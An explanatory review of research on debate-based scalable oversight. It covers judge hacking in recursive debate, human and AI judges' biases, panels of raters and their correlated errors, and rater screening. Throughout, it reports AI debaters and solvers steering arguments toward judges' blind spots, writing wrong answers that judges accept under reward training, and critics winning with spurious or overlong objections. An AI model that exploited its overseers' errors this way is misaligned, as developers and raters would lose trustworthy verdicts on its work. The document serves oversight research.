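A judge's systematic mistakes are especially dangerous in debate because a debater can learn what they are. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In a talk the same year, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris described debaters steering their arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

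In a recursive debate, the debaters divide a hard question into smaller claims and choose one they disagree about. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide, and her verdict on it settles the whole debate.

Suppose Ana is judging a debate in which one system has to argue that boiling tap water removes lead. The system could claim that lead escapes with the steam. Its opponent disputes this, and Ana rejects the claim because she has seen the scale that boiling leaves in a kettle. The system could instead claim that heat destroys whatever makes water unsafe. The opponent replies that heat kills germs but can't destroy a metal. Ana still accepts the claim, because she remembers official notices telling people to boil their water. The opponent challenged the right claim in both debates, but the dishonest system won the second by ending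 it on a claim that Ana misjudges.

The judge's average accuracy therefore says little about how safe the debate is. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a small share e of simple false claims, and a dishonest debater has N lines of argument that each end in a different false claim. If her errors are independent, the chance that at least one line works is

1 − (1 − e)^N.

| Lines of argument available | Judge who accepts 1% of false claims | Judge who accepts 5% of false claims |
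|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 70 | 51% | 97% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

The better judge is much safer against a debater with ten lines of argument, but has little advantage against one with 300. These figures are invented, and they assume that the debater knows which line will work. A system can learn this in training, where it is rewarded when a line succeeds with the judge. The figures also treat each line as an independent chance to mislead the judge, but someone who is wrong about whether boiling removes lead from water is probably wrong about arsenic too.

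A suspicious judge is vulnerable to the same tactic in reverse. A dishonest critic can defeat a true answer by finding just one true step that the judge refuses to believe.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI's research programme, proposes a partial fix. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim, Bob tries to refute it, and the rules let Bob change some of the judge's answers. If Alice's case depends on one mistaken verdict, Bob can reverse it and win, so Alice needs an argument that still holds if a few verdicts are reversed. Some true claims will probably fail too, because only one line of reasoning supports them.

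### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also win when the judge makes no mistake. It can present a long argument with an error somewhere among hundreds of steps, each of which looks plausible. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error in a reasonable time. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem and good human input among the things debate needs before developers can rely on it.

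Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 as an answer. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover has to challenge an estimate to continue the debate. The estimator can express doubt about an argument without finding the faulty step. Under certain conditions, this lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one uses. One condition is that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The judge still has to decide the simplest claims, so this method doesn't change Ana's belief about boiling water.

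### What misleads people who judge debates

Early experiments with people gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were wrong after 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and their individual accuracy varied less in debate. When they misjudged a debate, it was usually because the honest side had chosen poor quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges often made mistakes by ending the debate too early.

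If debate reduces the differences between judges, it matters less which judge a developer chooses. But the debaters in these experiments helped mainly by showing the judge evidence she lacked, and it is harder for debate to help a judge who misreads evidence she already has.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave both debaters the same facts and changed how one of them argued. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles: making an early point dominate the case, arguing at greater length, using technical jargon, or including logical fallacies. They applied each style to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. Each of 369 people judged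 one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

The rewritten side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, enough to turn an even contest into about 59 to 41. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study had too few judges per style to establish an effect for any single style. Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulative style. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

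Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on matters such as motive or opportunity.

Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the honest side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier.

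### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared judges who were likely to err in different directions. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people who shared the scientific mainstream's views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave a verdict and their confidence in it, heard either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then judged again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had access to relevant sources. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

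The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The last two rows of the table are calculated here from the published counts.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after debate | 64.2%, 71.1% | 62.0%, 69.0% |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 63.4%, 55.9% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| Share of right consultants whom judges believed | 86% | 82% |
| Share of wrong consultants whom judges believed (false positive rate) | 71% | 53% |

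Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, than for sceptics, at 4.7. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The advantages differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they gave up the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

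The sceptics had better discrimination when they faced a single adviser (29 points, against 15 for the other group). A developer who excluded them for disagreeing with the scientific consensus would have lost the better judges of single advisers. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a confident chatbot. But with only 34 people in each group, a few unusually trusting or wary judges could account for much of the difference. After debate, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

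Debate also helped judges who were unsure at the start. Among those whose initial confidence was 40% or lower, 76.7% were right after debate and 56.4% after consultancy. Among the most confident, the figures were 70.7% and 63.4%.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%.

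*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate improved human accuracy and consultancy did not. Neither experiment used debaters trained to win over human judges. A trained debater might find and use the beliefs that separate sceptics from the mainstream.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges. They also gave AI judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. They may be useful for reaching accurate verdicts, but they are a poor way to find out who can be misled because they make fewer mistakes than the people they imitate.

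### When the judge already knows what the model thinks

Most chatbots are usually right, unlike a consultant who is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew the model's answer and knew that the model was usually but not always right. A judge in this situation can do fairly well by agreeing with every answer.

In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions that were too hard for most non-specialists. GPT-4 had answered 75% of these questions correctly. The participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after discussing the question with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate without replies. Reading both sides made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, but no more accurate overall.

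These results can both be true because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If reading both sides raised accuracy by g points on those questions and lowered it by l points on the rest, the overall change would be

0.25g − 0.75l.

If a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a gain of 12 points where it is wrong would be cancelled by a loss of only four points where it is right. A well-argued case for a wrong answer can lead a judge to distrust a right one. Debate between systems that are usually right could cause the same loss, and experiments that make the consultant wrong half of the time would understate it.

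In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. People can usually find support for a claim they already half believe if they search for it. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested, so the studies are stronger evidence against those methods than against debate as a whole.

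Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may mostly have answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the chatbot can answer every question they can.

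### What training does when the judge is another AI model

The debaters in these human studies did not learn from the judges' verdicts. Researchers have studied this kind of learning mainly with AI judges, which can supply the very large number of verdicts that training needs. The remaining results in this section come from AI judges and may not hold for people.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accepted the answer. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge read the solution and the critique before voting,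 and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

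The slightly higher peak in accuracy matters less than the fact that accuracy doesn't fall afterward. On a task with no known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to drop and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The judge could still be exploited in debate. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The solver already gains when the judge accepts wrong answers, and adding a critic creates a second player who gains when the judge rejects right ones. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

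Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, published on LessWrong in 2026, in which the model's critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. This judge hacking grew worse during training even as the model's solutions became more accurate. The starting model had almost mastered the problems, and Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how much it could reason before answering. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, so nobody can say which difference produced their better result. Together, the experiments show that rising accuracy doesn't prove that the judge is still sound.

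### Judge ability or the gap between model and judge

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, although adding a round in which the solver answered the critic compensated for this. This could be because how easily a model can exploit a judge depends on the judge's own errors, or because it depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the judge's. If the second explanation is right, any fixed group of human judges will become less reliable as models improve.

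Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two. He trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using AI judges of different sizes and no debate. He measured each judge's ability as the chance that it would score a right answer above a wrong one, which is a form of discrimination.

| Judge of the smallest model | Answers accepted, before and after training | Model's actual accuracy, before and after |
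|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones came to accept fewer wrong answers. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the correlation between the judge's ability and the depth of the hacking was −0.69. The judge's lead in ability over its model poorly predicted how soon it was fooled. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge with a smaller lead.

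Wang acknowledges that twelve combinations are too few to rule out the gap explanation. His judges were also at least as large as the models in all but one combination, whereas debate is meant for models that have surpassed their judges. Judges of seven or eight billion parameters from different developers varied widely in how deeply they were fooled, so size alone is a poor guide to a judge's resistance, and a person's general ability may be a poor guide too.

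Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between players of unequal capability. Of the four kinds of contest they tested, debate gave the overseer the best chance of winning at a given capability gap, but that chance fell in all four as the gap widened. A good judge and a small gap may therefore both help.

### Whether the weakest judges gain most

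Weak judges miss the most on their own, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that whether debate helps them most depends on what they do with the criticism. They paired a stronger AI model with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

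Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, mainly by lowering the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony instead of a claim it could test.

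On the programming problems, debate helped the judge that solved 65% of them alone, but not the judges that solved 52% and 59%. On the logic problems, it helped judges that solved only 13% and 29% alone. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a judge who is poor at solving a problem can still benefit from debate, provided it can check an objection once someone has made it.

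A reader objected that the study's accuracy measure depends partly on how often a judge says yes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a LessWrong summary, Elasky and his co-authors accept the point and say they repeated the analysis with Youden's J, which is calculated the same way as discrimination. They maintain that debate's advantage is real.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Longer debates may still matter in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round protected a weaker judge.

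Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that a weak judge should have less to decide. In their method, two AI consultants start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. If they agree, the judge checks their answer; otherwise, the judge chooses between the two. On expert-level questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, in which neither side may concede.

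The reason for the improvement is easiest to see in a simplified version of their formula. If one consultant starts with the right answer and the judge accepts whatever the two agree on, then

judge's accuracy = P(both end with the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two opposing answers. In standard debate the consultants always disagree, so accuracy is simply q, which is about 50% for a judge who can't follow the arguments. Suppose that under the collaborative method the consultants agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in 15%. The same judge would then be right 67.5% of the time.

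The judge makes fewer decisions on her own but is no better at detecting deception. In the 25% of cases where the consultants agree on a wrong answer, she accepts it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both methods. Irving and his co-authors wanted an opponent because they did not want to assume honesty.

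Elasky's critic is a compromise between the two, since it may agree with the proposer but is not supposed to seek agreement. It still needs a judge who will check what it says. Whether a human rater does so probably depends on time and tiredness as well as ability. A rater with three minutes per question may treat the critic's argument as just another confident opinion, as the AI judges did in the pairings where debate failed.

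## Panels of raters: when errors cancel and when they add up

A developer who can't rely on any single rater could show each answer to several and follow the majority. If one rater accepts the false advice to boil tap water to remove lead, the others might outvote her. This works when raters make mistakes independently, because most of the others will usually judge the answer correctly. But if an answer misleads most people in the same way, a majority vote is more likely to give the wrong verdict than a single rater is.

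### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the case for panels in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely (independence). If both conditions hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

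Suppose a wrong answer has a chance e of deceiving any given judge, and an odd number K of judges vote on it. The chance that it deceives a majority is

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(K,k) · e^k · (1 − e)^(K−k), for k from (K+1)/2 to K,

where C(K,k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are deceived. With five judges, each deceived 30% of the time, this gives

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

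The panel is wrong about half as often as one judge. But if someone crafts an argument that deceives each judge 60% of the time, the same formula gives the panel a 68% chance of being wrong, which is worse than one judge alone.

| Judges on the panel | Wrong majority, if each is deceived 30% of the time | Wrong majority, if each is deceived 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
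| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |

The judges in the last column are still independent, but they fail because they are not competent on that question, though they may be competent on most others. Suppose that three-quarters of wrong answers are ordinary and deceive each judge 20% of the time, while a quarter are crafted and deceive each judge 60% of the time. The average is again a safe-looking 30%, but a panel of five is wrong on 21% of these answers, a panel of 11 on 20%, and a panel of 101 on 24%. The largest panel rejects almost every ordinary wrong answer but accepts almost every crafted one.

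### Why adding raters stops helping

The judges in that example never speak to each other, yet their errors are correlated across the set of answers. If Ana accepted a wrong answer, it was probably one of the more deceptive ones, so Ben is more likely to have accepted it too. The correlation ρ, which is 0 when two raters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together, is about 0.14 here.

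Variance measures how widely the share of deceived raters swings from one answer to the next. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for voters who are equally accurate:

variance = (1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

Multiplying this out separates it into two parts:

variance = e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)/K + e(1 − e)ρ.

The first part comes from each rater's own slips, and it shrinks as K grows because one person's slip rarely coincides with another's. The second part comes from whatever the raters have in common, and it doesn't depend on K, so adding raters doesn't reduce it. If e is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the variance falls from 0.21 for one rater to 0.076 for five and 0.044 for a hundred, but it can never fall below 0.042, which is the variance for five fully independent raters.

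Researchers often express this as an effective number of independent votes, K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ], which can't exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels of AI judges.

The effective number can still make a panel look better than it is. As *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out, the correlation between pairs of voters alone doesn't determine how often even three of them reach a correct majority. In the example with crafted answers, the formula equates an unlimited panel with seven independent judges, who would reach a wrong majority 13% of the time. The unlimited panel is wrong 25% of the time, because it accepts every crafted answer.

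### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI judges from seven developers. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli treated the majority label from a hundred people as the right answer for each pair. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes.

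The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate individually but made independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimity was weak evidence, since the judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

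People seemed roughly twice as independent. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset. This is probably too high for the present purpose, because he defined the right answer as whatever most people said, so the method can't detect a mistake that most people share. The sentences also weren't written to mislead anyone.

### Why training finds the errors that raters share

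Feedback training makes shared errors more common than they would be in an ordinary sample of answers. Suppose a model can write two misleading answers, one that deceives 30% of raters and one that deceives 60%. A single rater approves the second twice as often as the first. A majority of five approves it about four times as often (68% against 16%), and a majority of 101 almost never approves the first. The panel therefore increases the reward for tricks that work on most people while removing it for tricks that work on only a few.

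A panel is still better than a single rater if the model rarely finds an argument that deceives more than half of the raters. The manipulative rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested moved judges by 8.6 percentage points on average. If 30% of judges would have been wrong anyway, rhetoric of that strength raises the share to 39%, and a majority vote of five independent judges would be wrong 29% of the time. If judges were already evenly divided, the same rhetoric makes 59% of them wrong, and the panel would be wrong 66% of the time. Panels are therefore safest on questions that people find easy, but developers have the least need for panels on those questions.

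Developers can also change how many votes an answer needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses this choice for AI panels. If four of five judges must accept an answer instead of three, one that deceives 60% of them gets through 34% of the time, down from 68%. But a right answer that each judge accepts 80% of the time passes 74% of the time, down from 94%. The stricter rule makes the panel reject more answers, both right and wrong, without making any judge better at telling them apart.

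Some panels average scores instead of counting votes. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of AI juries, proves that one corrupted judge can shift a plain average without limit. It proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. This protects against a faulty minority, but not against a weakness that most members share.

### Debate before a jury

Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy for judge hacking. Several people judge the same debate, and the organisers combine their verdicts.

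A panel could be much harder to mislead than a single judge. By the previous section's calculation, a dishonest debater with 70 lines of argument has a 97% chance of misleading a single judge who accepts 5% of simple false claims. If five jurors each make such mistakes independently, a majority would accept a given false claim only about 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 70 lines works falls to 8%.

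The calculation depends on jurors being wrong about different claims. Voudouris says that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining votes can amplify a bias that jurors share. Other people besides Ana have seen official notices telling people to boil their water. If those notices would lead 60% of potential jurors to make her mistake, a dishonest debater would be more likely to win over a majority of five jurors than to win over a single juror.

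### What happened when people voted

The written version of the proposal left open whether to weight jurors' votes by confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues collected evidence on all four questions in a study accepted at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers analysed the verdicts of 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the competing claim was that the government had only funded research and then given up on it. Participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed. The researchers used these answers to make up a sample in which about half started out right and half wrong. Each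 person chose between the specific claims, read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

| Who decided | Right at the start | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Three people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
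| Three people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who discussed the debate in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed it with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among single judges, about 21% switched from the wrong claim to the right one after debate, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy produced no improvement, but it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

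The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the evidence that accuracy improved within the debate group. People in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

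The voting results support juries less strongly than they seem to. The researchers simulated the juries by sorting people who had read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three and calculating what each group would have decided. Individuals in those experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after the debate. Most of the rise to 62.5% therefore came from the debate, and pooling the votes added a few points at most. Condorcet's formula wouldn't predict a much larger gain, since the majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time is right 63% of the time.

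Weighting by confidence added only another 2.8 percentage points, or two groups out of 72, but some independent evidence suggests that confidence is informative. When people reported a confidence of at least 85 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgments were that confident. A model trained against a confidence-weighted panel would gain by making deceived people feel sure, and consultancy already had that effect without any training.

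The results also varied with what the group's members believed at the start. Groups in which most people held the right general belief reached the right verdict 83% of the time after debate. In groups where most held the wrong one, debate raised the share of right verdicts from 19% to 42%, so a majority vote was still wrong more often than right.

### Whether raters should talk to each other

A vote can't spread knowledge that only one member has. If Ben is the only person on a panel of five who knows that lead stays in the pot, the other four can outvote him. In a discussion, he could explain why they are wrong.

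In the study by Carro and colleagues, group discussion barely changed accuracy but raised average confidence from 66 to 71. Groups talked for three to ten minutes, with a researcher encouraging everyone to take part. People who talked with two AI judges, one assigned to each side, improved by less than three points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

In more favourable research, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018 that even one-minute discussions in small groups improved a crowd's combined answers. Participants estimated numbers, such as the height of a building, so a group could reject an absurd number or settle between two plausible ones. Jurors choosing between two claims can't compromise, and they may have little left to tell each other because they have already heard the best arguments for both sides.

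The experiments with AI judges show that discussion can make panels less accurate. Carro and colleagues built each panel from copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to start with the right general belief and others with the wrong one. In three-judge panels where most members started with the right belief, the majority was right 93% of the time after the debate. When the judges then had to discuss the case and agree, this fell to 82%. Part of the drop may come from counting panels that failed to agree as wrong, but these were only 4% of all panels.

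The main cause seems to have been conformity. In uniform three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When panels had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed theirs. Minority judges were no less likely to switch when they were right. Across the uniform panels of three, those who started with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time.

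Diverse panels, which combined five models from three developers, did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 51% to 48%. Unlike in uniform panels, minority judges who were wrong changed their minds more often than those who were right. This reversal was clear with seven judges but could have been chance with three. Enlarging a panel without changing its composition did not reliably improve accuracy, whether the judges voted or talked.

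Carro and colleagues call their multi-judge results preliminary. They tested only two panel sizes with AI judges and never had a diverse AI panel vote. They wrote the claims themselves, and no specialist checked the claims. They also assigned the debaters' positions, so the study measures how juries handle ordinary arguments and doesn't test a debater that searches for the claims on which a jury is weakest.

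### What diversity should mean

Unlike the uniform panels, the diverse AI panels combined different models, and the researchers also gave their members different demographic descriptions, covering race, religion, gender, disability and political affiliation. The experiment can't show which difference mattered, but the theory gives a reason to doubt that demographic labels alone would help. Pooling works when different arguments deceive different members. Five people of different ages, religions and nationalities may all remember the same notices about boiling water, so the same argument about lead could mislead them all. A group that includes a plumber and a chemist may be much harder to mislead about lead, even if everyone in it has the same age and background.

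Demographic variety sometimes brings different knowledge and experience, and it helps to the extent that it does. But in the evidence on who falls for AI answers, the link between age and being deceived ran in opposite directions for exam questions and photographs, so a panel balanced by age might have well-spread errors on one task and not on the other. Choosing raters with opposed beliefs may work better. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the mainstream and sceptical judges disagreed about the subject but were about equally accurate before any debate, so they were probably wrong about different claims.

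Superficial variety among AI judges has also done little to prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than those of two models from different developers, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Of the errors that each of two decision models was most confident about, the language models repeated 96% for one and 87% for the other. Independent errors would have coincided about half the time.

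Judges with a common origin can also make mistakes different enough for a vote to correct some of them. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three methods of classifying speakers in recordings of council meetings, all using the same AI model but with different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was more accurate than any of the three alone. A developer might show one rater an answer by itself, another its sources, and a third an opponent's criticism. However, nobody was trying to deceive the council-meeting classifiers. A trained model might still find an argument that deceives all three raters.

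A panel whose raters make different mistakes can be more accurate than one whose raters are individually better but make the same mistakes. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. If three raters make mistakes independently, and two are right 70% of the time and one 60%, the majority is right 74% of the time. A developer who hired only the highest scorers could miss this gain, particularly if those raters all learned the subject from the same course.

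To find out whether raters' errors differ, a developer has to give them the same questions with known answers and compare which ones they get wrong. The test should include wrong answers that a model has been trained to make persuasive, because raters who make unrelated mistakes on ordinary questions may all believe the same persuasive wrong answer.

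## Screening and weighting raters by measured reliability

A developer who has tested raters on questions with known answers can screen out those who score badly, or keep everyone and give better scorers more weight. Either approach protects against deception only if the test measures how easily raters are deceived, and most tests that developers have described measure something else.

### How developers choose raters

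*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives one of the fuller accounts of how raters were screened. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and compared answers, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI also scored their replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7 and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. It looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively. It wanted people who noticed sensitive content, and none of these criteria shows whether a candidate would believe a fluent false answer.

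*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports 40 of these contractors and found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or later work.

Meta selected raters for its Llama 2 chatbot in four stages, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They then answered 42 questions about sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In a third test, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they wrote replies to at least six prompts.

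Some clients rely on a worker's record instead. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets them admit only workers with a high approval rate, the share of past work that other clients accepted. A client who can't tell a good judgment from a bad one will approve both, so a high rate mainly shows that a worker follows instructions and finishes the job.

Developers can also keep testing raters after hiring them. In the project behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed items with known answers into the ordinary work and used the results to estimate how far to trust each worker. Workers could not tell these items from the rest at first, but they could later, because training changed the model's writing while the test items stayed the same. Items written by the original model also cannot contain tricks that the model learned afterwards,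 so they do not test whether raters would catch those tricks.

### What a known-answer item tests

In a typical known-answer item, one reply is plainly worse. It may be off topic, contradict itself or ignore half of the question. Anyone who reads both replies will choose correctly, so the item catches people who click at random. This is useful because a reward model can't learn anything from random clicks. But Ana reads carefully and would pass. She picked the wrong advice about lead because it was well presented, and an item with a badly presented wrong answer can't reveal that weakness.

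To test how easily raters are deceived, the developer needs wrong answers that are built to deceive. It could take questions that experts have settled, have a model write the most convincing wrong answers it can, and keep those that mislead a fair share of trial raters. The developer would regularly need new items written by the latest version of the model.

Adding a few such items to an ordinary test will make little difference if the developer looks only at the total score. Suppose a rater gets 98% of ordinary items right but only 40% of deceptive ones, and deceptive items make up 5% of the test. Her total is 95.1%, which is above a pass mark of 90%, so the developer has to score the deceptive items separately. The test also needs right answers, including some that look unimpressive, or a rater could pass by rejecting everything.

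Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators, but the trained model still misled most of them, perhaps because the practice items were less persuasive than the later answers.

Agreement with the developer's staff is an even less certain measure, because the staff can be wrong. If the staff have the wrong answer to 10% of the test questions, a rater who knows every right answer will agree with them only 90% of the time, while a rater who makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100%. Screening by agreement then favors raters who share the staff's errors, and shared errors make panels fail.

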